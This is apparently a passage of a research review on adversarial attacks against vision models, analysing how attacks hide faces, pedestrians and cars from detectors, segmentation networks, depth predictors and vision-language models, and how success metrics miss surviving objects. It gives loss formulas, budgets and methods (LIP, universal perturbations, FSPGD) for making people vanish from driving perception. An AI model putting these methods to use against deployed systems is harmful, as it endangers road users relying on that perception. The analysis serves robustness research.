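| PSPNet trained with SegPGD, Pascal VOC | 79.1 → 46.2 | 23.3 → 5.9 | 36.1 → 13.3 |
| PSPNet trained with SegPGD, Cityscapes | 83.3 → 69.8 | 31.2 → 20.3 | 32.4 → 22.7 |

The first model is more than five times as robust as the second by pooled mIoU, but the two are about equal by the per-image score. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the first model stays accurate on the largest objects at the expense of the small ones. The predicted masks for two bird photographs fit this explanation, since the attacks delete the small birds completely and leave much of the large one. The accuracy figure also understates the damage because it includes background pixels, which make up 74 per cent of the Pascal VOC validation set. Without them, the first model's accuracy under attack drops from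 70.6 to 55.5 per cent.

Missing objects may not account for the whole gap between the two averages. In the per-image formula, a class that isn't in the photograph contributes a zero if the model wrongly assigns it even one pixel. An attack that makes the model label part of a sofa as "dog" in a photograph with no dog therefore lowers the image's score under both classes. Wang and colleagues use a per-image average that leaves out absent classes whatever the model predicts, which would separate the two effects. Halmosi and colleagues did not score individual objects, so their numbers don't measure how many small ones disappeared.

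Per-image averaging still treats all objects of the same class in an image as a single region, so the example street with only its large car left scores 0.90, as before. Wang and colleagues found that per-image and per-instance scores are usually very similar, and they recommend the per-image score where a dataset has no instance labels. But they measured this on unattacked images. An attack that hides some cars but not others can make the two scores very different. In the example, the per-image score is 0.90 and the per-instance score is 0.20.

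### Counting an attack as a success or a failure

Many studies score each attacked image as a success or a failure and report the share of successes. For image classifiers, *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines attack success rate as the percentage of attacked images that are misclassified. For a street with five cars, researchers must also decide whether success means hiding every car or at least one. Hiding four of the five is a failure under the first definition and a success under the second. For detectors, the survey also lists the percentage decrease in correctly detected objects, which is close to coverage. Studies of face detection similarly count success per face.

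A benchmark for vision-language models shows how the treatment of a second instance can differ from task to task. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *One Object, Multiple Lies*, test whether one attacked image can make a model mistake an object for something else in four tasks. For an attack that should turn a cat into a dog, the rules are as follows:

- **Captioning:** the caption must mention a dog and must not mention a cat.
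- **Detection:** when the model lists all the objects it finds, one of them must be a dog whose box overlaps the original cat's box with an IoU above 0.6.
- **Region categorisation:** when given the cat's box, the model must answer "dog".
- **Localisation:** when asked to find a dog, the model must return a box that overlaps the cat's by the same margin.

Suppose the image contains two cats and the attack changes only one. A caption such as "a dog and a cat on a sofa" fails the first rule, but the attack can still pass the other three, which concern only the location of the attacked cat. Zhao and colleagues report two overall success rates, one for all four tasks and one for at least three. If the attack passes the other three rules, the untouched cat makes it fail by the first measure but not by the second.

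If the attack accidentally changes both cats, the caption "Two dogs on a sofa" counts as a success. In the localisation task, however, the model now has two dogs to choose from and may return the wrong box, which counts as a failure.

Neither situation can arise in the benchmark if its filters worked as intended. Zhao and colleagues chose 3,000 COCO images with at most five objects each, and required every category to be unique within its image "to avoid ambiguity". They also excluded images that already contained the target category. The attacked object had to fill 10 to 50 per cent of the image and appear in at least three of its five human-written captions. These conditions are sensible for comparing tasks, but they exclude scenes with repeated objects.

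The results therefore give a baseline for images where no second instance can interfere. With a budget of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues' attack on the model Florence-2 succeeded in 76.5 per cent of cases for captioning, 56.5 per cent for detection, 84.9 per cent for region categorisation and 64.9 per cent for localisation. It succeeded in all four tasks for 47.1 per cent of the images and in at least three for 60.9 per cent. So it succeeded in exactly three tasks for 13.8 per cent of the images, and the failure in the fourth had a cause other than a missed second instance. If the benchmark included repeated objects, missed instances would add to that group, and the overall rates alone wouldn't separate them from the other failures.

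The same filters limit what the benchmark can show about localisers. Zhao and colleagues normally gave their attack the correct box from the dataset. When they used boxes from the detector YOLOv10 instead, the success rate for all four tasks fell from 47 to 45 per cent. But with only one cat in the picture, the detector could not choose the wrong cat or miss a second one.

Tests on newer segmentation models still have this gap. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) includes an experiment on SAM 3 with ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes. The experiment uses only the first annotated target in each image, marked for the model with points or a box. If that target is one of several chairs, the model is not prompted to segment the others. With boxes, the attack reduced mIoU to 15.8 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent for the best earlier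 attack.

SAM 3 takes a phrase such as "chair" as a prompt to segment every chair in the image. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports that an attack on text-prompted segmentation cut mIoU from 78.42 to 3.96 per cent on images from SA-CO, a dataset built for this task. Measured by area, the segmentation failed almost completely, but some instances may still have survived the attack. If the score treats all matching objects as one region, the example street has an IoU of 2.5 per cent when one small car's mask is intact and the other four are gone.

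## Attacking many faces at once: perturbations that interfere with one another

An attack can fail on an instance even when it targets that instance and changes its pixels. The most direct controlled evidence comes from a face detector, not a segmentation model. In *Using LIP to Gloss Over Faces in Single-Stage Face Detection Networks*, Yang, Wiliem and colleagues (2017) hid a lone face from such a detector every time. When they attacked 81 copies of a face together in one image, fewer than one in five went undetected.

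They attributed the failures to interference, in which the perturbation for one face weakens the perturbation for another. Their success rate is the number of faces removed divided by the number detected before the attack, so it measures coverage using boxes instead of masks.

The detector, HR, is a convolutional network with 25 sub-detectors, each for faces of a different size. It proposes many overlapping boxes per face and finds the face if even one box survives. The attack therefore has to lower the score of every box at every size. For face $i$, the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the sum of these boxes' losses, each measured against the label "not a face", and the attack tries to reduce the total over all faces.

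### How far one face's perturbation reaches

Each output of a convolutional network depends on a limited area of the image, its theoretical receptive field, but some pixels in that area affect the output more than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the influence of pixel $(i,j)$ on an output $y$ by the derivative $\partial y/\partial x_{ij}$, the rate at which the output changes with the pixel's value. The effective receptive field is the set of pixels whose influence is not negligible.

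Influence is concentrated in the middle because central pixels have more routes to the output. In a one-dimensional network of ten layers, where every unit adds up two neighbouring units from the layer below, eleven inputs reach the final output. The middle input has 252 routes to it, while each end input has one. Luo and colleagues proved that in simplified networks the influence approaches a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve as layers are added. In a trained network for segmenting street scenes, the theoretical receptive field was 505 × 505 pixels, but the effective receptive field was about 150 pixels across.

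An attack's gradient has the same shape. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss for one box is

$$\nabla_x \ell=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

where $f$ is the detector's score for that box. The first factor is a single number and the second is the map of influence. The perturbation for a face is therefore strongest around that face, with a faint tail that extends beyond the effective receptive field and into the fields of its neighbours.

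To set a boundary, Yang and colleagues averaged the influence maps of several faces and looked for the area that held 90 per cent of the total influence. They settled on a square of 80 × 80 pixels for small faces and 140 × 140 for large ones. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 pixels would fit the smaller square. It would fall to 14 per cent of its peak at 40 pixels from the centre, 1 per cent at 60 and 0.03 per cent at 80.

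A tail does no harm if it pushes the neighbour's pixels in a direction that also helps to hide the neighbour, but it can push them the other way. Yang and colleagues cite Metzen and others, who showed in an earlier attack on semantic segmentation that the gradients for different target pixels may point in opposite directions.

### Grids of identical faces

For the controlled test, Yang and colleagues took 50 faces from WIDER FACE, a dataset of difficult and often crowded photographs, and resized each to 30 × 30 pixels. They pasted copies of one face onto a blank image in a square grid, then varied the number of copies and the spacing. Because the copies are identical, differences between faces can't explain why the attack fails on some of them.

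They ran two attacks, both of which use the gradient of the summed loss, $G=\nabla_x\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i$. I-FGSM is essentially PGD started from the clean image:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\bigl(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(G)\bigr).$$

The step $\alpha$ was one brightness level, the budget was 20 levels (20/255), and the attack could take up to 40 steps. The other attack adapts DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest sufficient change. It keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values:

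$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\left(\delta-\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert_2^2}\right).$$

| Faces in the image | Spacing (pixels) | Hidden by I-FGSM (%) | Hidden by DeepFool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 40 | 34 | 67.5 |
| 16 | 60 | not tested | 91.8 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 | 99.7 |
| 16 | 160 | 38.9 | not tested |
| 81 | 40 | 18.3 | 11.0 |

Of 81 faces, I-FGSM hid about 15 and DeepFool about 9. Spreading out 16 faces almost completely restored DeepFool's effectiveness, as the Gaussian account predicts, because the tails have almost vanished at 80 pixels.

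I-FGSM barely recovered, even at 160 pixels. Yang and colleagues note that DeepFool produces sparser perturbations. This matters because DeepFool changes a pixel very little if its gradient is tiny, whereas the sign function in I-FGSM gives the same pixel a full step. I-FGSM's perturbation therefore stays strong far from any face, where gradients are small.

DeepFool's fall to 11.0 per cent may also be due to its step size. The attack divides each step by the squared length of the whole gradient, which grows with the number of faces. If the gradients of 81 identical faces didn't overlap at all, each face's pixels would move only 1/81 as far per step as those of a lone face, and the attack might run out of steps. Testing a grid of 81 widely spaced faces would have separated this effect from interference, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

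### Three ways to combine the gradients

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to keep each face's perturbation within that face's effective receptive field. Write $g_i=\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_i$ for the gradient of face $i$ alone. Let $C_i$ be a mask that is 1 inside the square around face $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $C_\cup$ be 1 wherever at least one $C_i$ is 1. The three methods they compared differ in the array $R$ that determines each step:

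$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{whole image:}\quad & R=\sum_i g_i\\
\text{sum, then crop:}\quad & R=C_\cup\cdot\sum_i g_i\\
\text{crop each face, then sum:}\quad & R=\sum_i C_i\cdot g_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The I-FGSM versions then move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction given by the sign of $R$. The last formula is Localized Instance Perturbation (LIP), which Yang and colleagues propose, and it needs a separate gradient computation for every face. One version of LIP uses all the boxes on a face, and the other uses only the box with the highest loss. Both still run the detector on the whole image to compute $g_i$. Yang and colleagues warn that cropping each face and attacking it alone may give an incomplete perturbation, because the surroundings contribute to the gradient.

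On the grids with 40-pixel spacing, summing and then cropping hid 85 per cent of the faces when there were 36, but only 51 per cent when there were 81. LIP with one box per face stayed above 90 per cent.

Cropping after the sum can't remove a tail that lies inside another face's square. Suppose that at a pixel inside face 1's square, the gradient of face 1 is +0.30 and every other face contributes −0.005. With 36 faces, the sum is 0.30 − 0.175 = +0.125, so the pixel still moves in the direction that hides face 1. With 81 faces, the sum is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so the pixel moves the wrong way. LIP leaves out every face whose square doesn't contain the pixel. When faces are 40 pixels apart, at most four of the 80-pixel squares overlap at any point, so the sum includes at most four gradients instead of 81.

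Immediate neighbours probably don't account for the whole decline. The share of faces with neighbours on all sides rises from 44 per cent in a grid of 36 to 60 per cent in a grid of 81, but there was a much larger increase, from 15 to 49 per cent, in the share of faces that survived cropping after the sum. Faces two or more rows away must have contributed too, or some other effect grew with the size of the grid.

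The overlap between the squares also casts doubt on the explanation. At 40-pixel spacing, the squares together cover the entire grid. If the squares and the spacing are measured at the same image scale, cropping after the sum only clears the area outside the grid. This cropping raised success with 81 faces from 18.3 to 51 per cent, so much of the loss in success would come from the perturbation around the group, rather than from the tail of one face's perturbation reaching the next face. Yang and colleagues don't discuss this.

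They also inferred interference from the success rates rather than observing it directly. A direct test would hide one face in the grid, add the perturbation computed for its neighbour, and check whether the first face reappears.

### Results on photographs

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two sets of real photographs, all of FDDB and 1,000 validation images from WIDER FACE, which sorts its faces into three levels of difficulty. The figures are the percentages of detected faces that each I-FGSM version hid.

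| Dataset | Whole image | Sum, then crop | LIP, all boxes | LIP, one box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDDB | 53.9 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 93.8 |
| WIDER FACE, easy | 50.0 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 71.3 |
| WIDER FACE, medium | 44.1 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 65.7 |
| WIDER FACE, hard | 40.6 | 62.1 | 69.5 | 65.6 |

The WIDER FACE numbers in the paper's text differ somewhat from those in its table. The numbers here come from the table and agree with the detection rates listed beside them.

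Cropping accounts for most of the gain. On WIDER FACE, it adds 17 to 22 percentage points over the whole-image attack, and separate gradients add another 2 to 7. On FDDB, separate gradients add nothing, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the small number of faces per image. FDDB has 5,171 faces in 2,845 images, or 1.8 per image, compared with about 12 in WIDER FACE.

That explanation makes the whole-image result on FDDB harder to understand. The attack always made a lone face on a blank background disappear, but it missed 46 per cent of the faces in photographs that averaged fewer than two faces each. Either interference is severe even between two or three faces, or whole-image perturbations fail on photographs for some other reason that cropping also fixes. Success rates for the photographs with only one face would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't give them.

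Even LIP failed to hide about 30 per cent of the detected faces in WIDER FACE, so interference can't be the only reason that some faces remain detectable.

The version published at a conference in 2018 adds a test on Faster R-CNN, a general object detector. Yang and colleagues attacked its first stage, which proposes boxes, on 300 COCO images with an average of 15 objects each. They used the detector's output on the clean images as the correct answer. The whole-image attack cut average recall to 7.9 per cent, and cropping after the sum cut it to 2.2 per cent. They did not run LIP because this stage generates hundreds of boxes for each object, which would have required too much computation.

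Cropping helped here too, but the whole-image attack had already achieved most of the effect. The explanation doesn't require neighbouring objects to belong to the same class. In a street, the perturbation for a pedestrian could disturb the one for the car next to them. Repeated classes matter because objects of the same class, such as parked cars or people in a crowd, tend to be close together.

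### Does the same happen in segmentation models?

Segmentation attacks have a problem related to interference. With the usual cross-entropy loss, pixels that the attack has already flipped can dominate the gradient, as Matyasko and colleagues point out, so a hidden car can outweigh a neighbouring car that is still visible. Yang and colleagues' I-FGSM attack mostly avoids this. Its loss measures the distance from the label "not a face", so each face's gradient shrinks once the face is hidden, and the visible faces dominate the sum.

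The closest later evidence from segmentation models is in *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026). The attack has no access to gradients and sets a few pixels at a time to extreme colours. As the altered pixels accumulate, some labels that had already changed return to the original class, which Song and colleagues call reversion failure. The scoring rule from earlier work counted every change of label as progress, even a change back to the correct one. They replaced it with a rule that gives +1 for each newly mislabelled pixel and −1 for each one that reverts.

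The new rule made reversions much rarer. When Song and colleagues used it in an existing attack on PSPNet, the remaining mIoU on Pascal VOC fell from 53.6 to 30.4 per cent. On Cityscapes, it helped some attacks and hurt others. They counted reversions by pixel, and their method treats all the cars in an image as one region. Their results therefore show that later changes can undo earlier ones in a segmentation model, but not that a change aimed at one car undoes the attack on another.

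Other work on detectors doesn't settle the question either. An attack in *ADC* (2021) tended to succeed less often on COCO images with more objects. This could reflect interference, but the attack also had to pass a check for objects that don't suit their surroundings, and the paper suggests that a consistent scene is harder to fake when it contains more objects. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) tested only scenes with one face and left scenes with several to future work.

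Overlap between receptive fields can also help an attacker. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) found that a single background patch could affect more than one object when the objects were close together.

The faces in Yang and colleagues' grids were all small and square, while cars in a street vary in size and partly hide one another. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects are often easier to attack than large ones in segmentation models, so attacks on a grid of large objects might give different results.

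Both detectors were also convolutional, whereas many current segmentation models are transformers. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared effective receptive fields on Cityscapes, averaged over 100 images, in *SegFormer*. In DeepLabv3+, a convolutional network, the field stayed fairly small even at the deepest stage. In SegFormer, a transformer, influence was local in the early stages but spread widely across the image in the deepest one, and the final output combined strong local influence with wider influence.

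In a model like that, a square around one car wouldn't contain the car's effective receptive field, so spacing the cars further apart might do little to reduce interference. A perturbation on one car might also help to hide the others. No published experiment appears to have tested either possibility in a transformer or any other segmentation model.

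## Hiding every pedestrian or car: attacks aimed at a whole class

An attacker who wants to hide every pedestrian in a street scene can define the attack objective over the class "person" without separating individual pedestrians. A basic semantic segmentation network does not distinguish individual objects either, as *Fully Convolutional Instance-aware Semantic Segmentation* (2016) notes, and its own label map can serve as the localiser. The loss includes every pixel that the network labels "person", regardless of which pedestrian it belongs to.

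The network under attack also produces the mask, so this localiser includes every pedestrian the network detects. A pedestrian missing from the label map is already hidden from the network and needs no attack. CLIPSeg is separate from the attacked model, so it could miss a stop sign that the model detects.

The attack still has to change the predicted class of each pedestrian's pixels, because a semantic segmentation network lacks a single output like SAM 3's presence score, which determines whether a class is predicted to occur in the image.

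### Relabelling people as background

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, built an early attack of this kind against FCN-8s, a fully convolutional network. They ran the network on a clean Cityscapes image and edited its output into a false label map. With $y_i$ for the predicted label at pixel $i$, the target label is

$$t_i=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } y_i\neq\text{person}\\ y_{n(i)} & \text{if } y_i=\text{person,}\end{cases}$$

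where $n(i)$ is the nearest pixel with a label other than "person". A pedestrian on the pavement becomes pavement, and a group of five people becomes a patch of whatever surrounds the group. The attack then lowers the cross-entropy between the network's output and this map, using an early form of PGD that moves each pixel value by one brightness level per step.

On average over the validation images, the attack hid more than 85 per cent of person pixels and preserved more than 97 per cent of other pixels, with a perturbation budget of about 10/255.

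Fischer and colleagues then kept the perturbation only on the pixels labelled "person". In their example, most of the person pixels still disappeared. Over the whole validation set, the cropped perturbation hid a smaller share of person pixels at small budgets, but the share recovered at larger ones. The background stayed intact even at small budgets. They conclude that the noise on the people is especially important for hiding them.

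Fischer and colleagues did not compute a new perturbation for the smaller support region, so the result probably understates what an attack confined to people could do. Cropping may also have affected distant pedestrians most. Suppose the network's effective receptive field is a square of 80 × 80 (6,400) pixels. If the noise is cropped to a lone pedestrian of 4,000 pixels, 62 per cent of the noise in that square remains. For a pedestrian of 250 pixels, only 4 per cent remains. The paper does not break down its results by pedestrian size.

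Every recognised pedestrian in this experiment was perturbed and named. The cropped version therefore shows that a class can largely disappear when the attacker perturbs all of its instances, but it doesn't test whether noise on one pedestrian hides another.

### One perturbation for many streets

The same four researchers next removed the need to know where the pedestrians are. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed a single noise pattern from 1,700 Cityscapes training images that contain pedestrians, averaging the gradient over those images at each of 60 steps. They then added the pattern unchanged to images that they had not used to compute it. The pattern is a tile of 512 × 512 pixels, which appears twice, side by side, in the images they had reduced to 1,024 × 512 pixels.

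They kept the same kind of target map but weighted the two parts of the loss differently. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the network labels "person" in the clean image, $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy towards the target label at pixel $i$, and $N$ is the number of pixels, the attack minimises

$$\frac1N\Bigl[\omega\sum_{i\in P}\ell_i+(1-\omega)\sum_{i\notin P}\ell_i\Bigr].$$

The weight matters because person pixels are a small minority. At a budget of 10/255, Metzen and colleagues got the following results on new images:

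| $\omega$ | Weight of a person pixel relative to any other | Person pixels hidden (%) | Other pixels preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted loss | 1 | 41 | 96 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | 94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 83 | 91 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 88 | 89 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 92 | 86 |

An objective can thus target every pedestrian and still leave most of their pixels labelled as pedestrian if its other terms outweigh the terms for those pixels. Metzen and colleagues also dropped any pixel from the loss once it had its target label with confidence above 0.75, to reduce conflict between the gradients of different target pixels.

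With $\omega$ at 0.9999, they varied the budget and compared the training images with new ones:

| Budget | Person pixels hidden, training / new (%) | Other pixels preserved, training / new (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 40 / 34 | 95 / 94 |
| 5/255 | 93 / 81 | 84 / 85 |
| 10/255 | 100 / 92 | 87 / 86 |
| 20/255 | 100 / 93 | 89 / 87 |

At 10/255, one pattern hid practically every person pixel in all 1,700 training images, so the budget was large enough to reach every instance there. Metzen and colleagues attribute the failures on new images mostly to overfitting. More training images and smaller tiles both raised the share of hidden pixels, probably because each part of the pattern had to work on more pedestrians during training. Perturbations computed separately for each image achieved both aims almost perfectly.

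The pattern also worked on CamVid, another street dataset, where it hid 84.5 per cent of person pixels and preserved 79.6 per cent of the rest.

Both studies count pixels, so a distant pedestrian the attack fails to hide barely affects the score. In an image with 10,000 person pixels, hiding 92 per cent leaves 800, enough for three people of 250 pixels each to stay fully visible. Those 800 pixels could also be scattered across pedestrians who are otherwise hidden. Metzen and colleagues remark that the output looks uneven on close inspection, but they don't report how many whole people remained.

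### Instances that a class objective can leave behind

Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) later reused the nearest-neighbour map in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, applying it to ICNet, a fast network for driving. With a budget of 10/255, they removed the pedestrians from one Cityscapes image and the cars from another, leaving the other classes intact. Two filters then restored much of the original segmentation. One replaces small patches of the image with similar patches from clean photographs, and the other averages pixels whose surroundings look alike. Bär and colleagues scored the restored images by mIoU, which doesn't show whether the filters brought back every car or mainly the large ones.

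They also tried a universal perturbation that increases the network's internal activations without targeting any class. Cars and pedestrians disappeared in all four of their examples, along with much of the rest of the scene. The disappearance of a class is therefore weak evidence that an attack targeted it specifically.

Scores over the whole image have the opposite weakness. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports success rates of only around 15 per cent for the nearest-neighbour attack, because the attack targets few pixels. Such a low rate is a poor measure of how many pedestrians remained.

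The definition of the class can leave people visible too. Cityscapes labels pedestrians "person" and cyclists "rider". An attack on "person" leaves every cyclist visible, and the nearest-neighbour rule may relabel the pixels of a pedestrian standing beside a cyclist as "rider". *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021) avoids this by targeting both classes. It measures success by the share of targeted pixels changed and the share of other pixels preserved, so it doesn't count people either.

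Differences in size hinder attacks that must search without gradients. Song and colleagues argue that a search over the whole image concentrates its queries on a few regions that are large or easy to change. Their attack, SegPAR, therefore gives each class its own mask and reward. On Cityscapes, it cut PSPNet's mIoU from 79.3 to 5.7 per cent by changing 3.5 per cent of the pixels. An earlier whole-image search reduced it to 15.3 per cent by changing 4.6 per cent of the pixels, although SegPAR's different scoring rule explains part of the difference.

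The same argument applies within a class. SegPAR's reward counts pixels, so in the street with one car of 9,000 pixels and four of 250 each, disrupting the segmentation of the large car gives 36 times the reward of disrupting that of a small one. The search had roughly 1,000 queries per image and could use them up before it reached the small cars. Song and colleagues did not score individual cars, so how often this happens is unknown.

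### FSPGD and the similarity between cars

A universal pattern can hide pedestrians in new places only if the network responds to different pedestrians in similar ways. Park and colleagues examined this similarity inside the network and treated it as an obstacle to attacks that must transfer between models.

In a Cityscapes image, the feature vector at one car had high cosine similarity to the vectors at the other cars, which stood out from the rest of the image. This remained true after PGD and two segmentation attacks derived from it. Training probably contributes to this similarity. *Feature Collapse* (2023) describes how networks come to give the same representation to image patches that play the same role in a task, such as two patches of grass.

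Park and colleagues conclude that perturbations made around one car are "redundantly replicated on other instances of the same class". In their view, this makes the whole perturbation less varied and less likely to fool an unfamiliar model. Their attack, Feature Similarity PGD (FSPGD), tries to reduce the similarity by maximising two losses.

The external loss moves each feature away from its clean value. Let $f_i$ be the clean feature at position $i$, $g_i$ the attacked one, and $N$ now the number of positions in the feature map:

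$$L_{ex}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(f_i,g_i).$$

The internal loss makes positions that were similar in the clean image less similar to one another:

$$L_{in}=-\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{p\neq q}B_{pq}\cos(g_p,g_q),\qquad B_{pq}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\cos(f_p,f_q)>\tfrac12\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$K$ is the number of selected pairs. At step $t$ of $T$, the attack combines the losses as

$$L=\frac tT\,L_{ex}+\Bigl(1-\frac tT\Bigr)L_{in}.$$

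With 20 steps, the first uses only the internal loss, the eleventh weights the internal and external losses equally, and the last gives the external loss 95 per cent of the weight.

The internal loss selects any two positions with similar features, including two points on the same car or the same road. Park and colleagues describe it as acting on separate instances of a class, but the formula includes neither instances nor classes. Suppose one car covers 100 positions in the feature map and a distant car covers four. There are 400 pairs that link the two cars, but 4,950 pairs within the first car. A road covering 2,000 positions could add about two million more. In a typical street, pairs that link two different cars may be a very small part of this loss.

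Similarity also doesn't reliably indicate class. *Understanding Imbalanced Semantic Segmentation Through Neural Collapse* (2023) found that segmentation networks separate the average features of different classes less evenly than image classifiers do. The similarity threshold of one half may therefore pair a car with a truck as well as with another car.

### How well FSPGD works

Park and colleagues tested transfer between several networks with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the mIoU remaining after the attack, in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The numbers 50 and 101 give the depth of the network's ResNet encoder, which extracts features.

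| Dataset | Perturbation computed on → tested on | Clean | PGD | Best earlier attack | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | PSPNet-50 → DeepLabv3-101 | 82.9 | 59.4 | 35.3 | 16.8 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet-50 → DeepLabv3-101 | 67.2 | 19.4 | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet-50 → SegFormer | 60.6 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet-50 → Mask2Former | 68.2 | 59.7 | 50.1 | 47.3 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer → PSPNet-50 | 64.6 | 29.9 | 20.8 | 10.1 |

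FSPGD is clearly better at transferring between these convolutional networks, but its lead over the best earlier attack shrinks to about three points when transferring from PSPNet-50 to the two transformers. FSPGD isn't the strongest attack on the model used to compute the perturbation. On PSPNet-50, with Pascal VOC images, it left 3.4 per cent, while the RP-PGD attack left 0.4.

None of these scores measures how many cars disappeared, although at 3.3 per cent little of any class can have survived.

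The ablation of the two losses gives only limited support to the idea that similar cars are what hinders other attacks. The external loss worked well alone, while the internal loss was weak. An equal mixture throughout the run was no better than the external loss alone, and only the schedule that started with the internal loss and ended with the external one was clearly better.

Park and colleagues attribute this to the early steps diversifying the features and the later steps pushing them away from their clean values. The cause may also be unrelated to repeated objects. In the clean image, every similarity in the external loss is at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero. FSPGD starts from random noise, which moves it off that point, but the direction of its first steps would then depend heavily on the noise. Almost any other sensible loss might give the attack a better start. The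 ablation has no variant that starts with a different loss, so it can't separate the two explanations.

### Does noise on one car affect the others?

The claim of replication is plausible if it means that PGD finds similar noise for similar cars. In every experiment by Park and colleagues, the attack could change the whole image, so each car had its own perturbed pixels. The similarity maps therefore don't show that noise confined to one car changes the network's output at the next car.

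Two cars can have similar features without influencing each other. Suppose a network computes every feature by applying the same function $h$ to the patch of image around it. Cars 2 and 5 look identical and have the same patch $P$, so both have the feature $h(P)$. The attacker now adds noise $\delta$ to car 2, outside the patch around car 5:

$$g_2=h(P+\delta),\qquad g_5=h(P).$$

Car 5 keeps its feature and its label. The similarity between the two cars' features was 1 before the attack and is now $\cos(h(P+\delta),h(P))$, which is also the similarity between car 2's attacked and clean features. So the further the attack moves car 2's feature from its clean value, the less it resembles car 5's.

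In *Semi-convolutional Operators for Instance Segmentation*, Novotny, Albanie and colleagues (2018) showed that a network which applies the same local function everywhere must give identical copies of an object identical features. They trained a convolutional network to tell apart identical dots on a regular grid, but grouping the dots by their features gave almost random results. When they added each pixel's position to its features, the groups matched the dots almost perfectly.

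They also point out that exact copies are rare in photographs and that the receptive field of most convolutional networks covers nearly the whole image. Some influence between cars is therefore possible, but it may be faint, because the effective receptive field, where most of the influence is concentrated, can be much smaller. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes the same concentration in the image classifier ResNet-50, which is also the encoder in one of Park and colleagues' PSPNets, but PSPNet adds layers that combine information from across the scene.

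Similar features do let an attacker copy noise from one object to another. If $\delta$ hides car 2, the same $\delta$ pasted onto an identical car 5 should hide that car too. Metzen and colleagues' tiling does something close to this, since it gives two pedestrians 512 pixels apart the same noise. The copy may need careful placement. *How Shift Equivariance Impacts Metric Learning for Instance Segmentation* (2021) proves that a U-Net, a common segmentation network, must treat identical objects alike when the distance between them is a multiple of a fixed step. With four layers that each halve the resolution, the step is 16 pixels. At other distances, the network can give the two objects different features, so the copied noise may work less well.

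Influence between objects can also work against the attacker. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SegTrans* that segmentation networks use the surroundings of an attacked object to recover its correct label, for example by recognising a motorcycle from the person riding it. Their attack breaks up this context by computing gradients on copies of the image that keep only random rectangles and blank out the rest. It raised transfer success by 8.55 per cent on average over the best earlier method. Their example involves objects of different classes, but untouched parked cars might similarly help a network recover a perturbed car among them. The researchers did not test this.

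Similarity plays a more direct role in networks with attention, such as DANet, which Nakka and Salzmann included in their experiments. DANet recomputes the feature at each position as a weighted sum of the features at all positions, giving more similar features larger weights. Car 5's feature therefore depends partly on car 2's, so noise on car 2 can affect it at any distance. The weights also limit this effect, because car 2 counts for less in car 5's sum as the attack moves car 2's feature away from those of the other cars. The three remaining cars still contribute ordinary car features.

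## Removing one object by changing pixels outside it

A network recognises an object partly by its surroundings. Changing only the pixels inside an exact mask of one cyclist leaves those surroundings intact, so it may not hide the cyclist. Noise confined to the pixels labelled "person" did, however, hide most of the pedestrians in Fischer and colleagues' example.

The most direct comparison of support regions comes from depth prediction rather than segmentation. A depth network takes one photograph and estimates how far away each pixel is. An object disappears from its output when the predicted depth changes smoothly across the area the object occupies.

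### Inside the mask, outside it, or anywhere

Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, used 200 KITTI street scenes with labels for individual objects. To remove a cyclist, they erased the predicted depth inside the cyclist's mask and filled the gap by interpolating between the depths along its outline. With $d$ for the clean prediction, $\tilde d$ for the filled-in depth and $M$ equal to 1 inside the mask, the target is

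$$d^{t}=(1-M)\cdot d+M\cdot\tilde d .$$

The attack then used 500 gradient steps to optimise a perturbation, limited to 0.02 (about 5/255), to make the network predict this map. The target map keeps the original depth everywhere else, so the loss also penalises changes to other objects.

Wong and colleagues tried three support regions:

- **The whole image:** the cyclists and pedestrians in their examples disappeared completely. Most of the noise was on the target, but some was in the surrounding area.
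- **Only inside the mask:** one cyclist disappeared completely. In other cases, the attack removed the outer part of the figure and left the rest.
- **Only outside the mask:** parts of the target disappeared although none of its pixels had changed, and other parts remained.

The paper concludes that the network relies on context from across the scene. It illustrates the three settings with example images but gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often an attack inside the mask fails.

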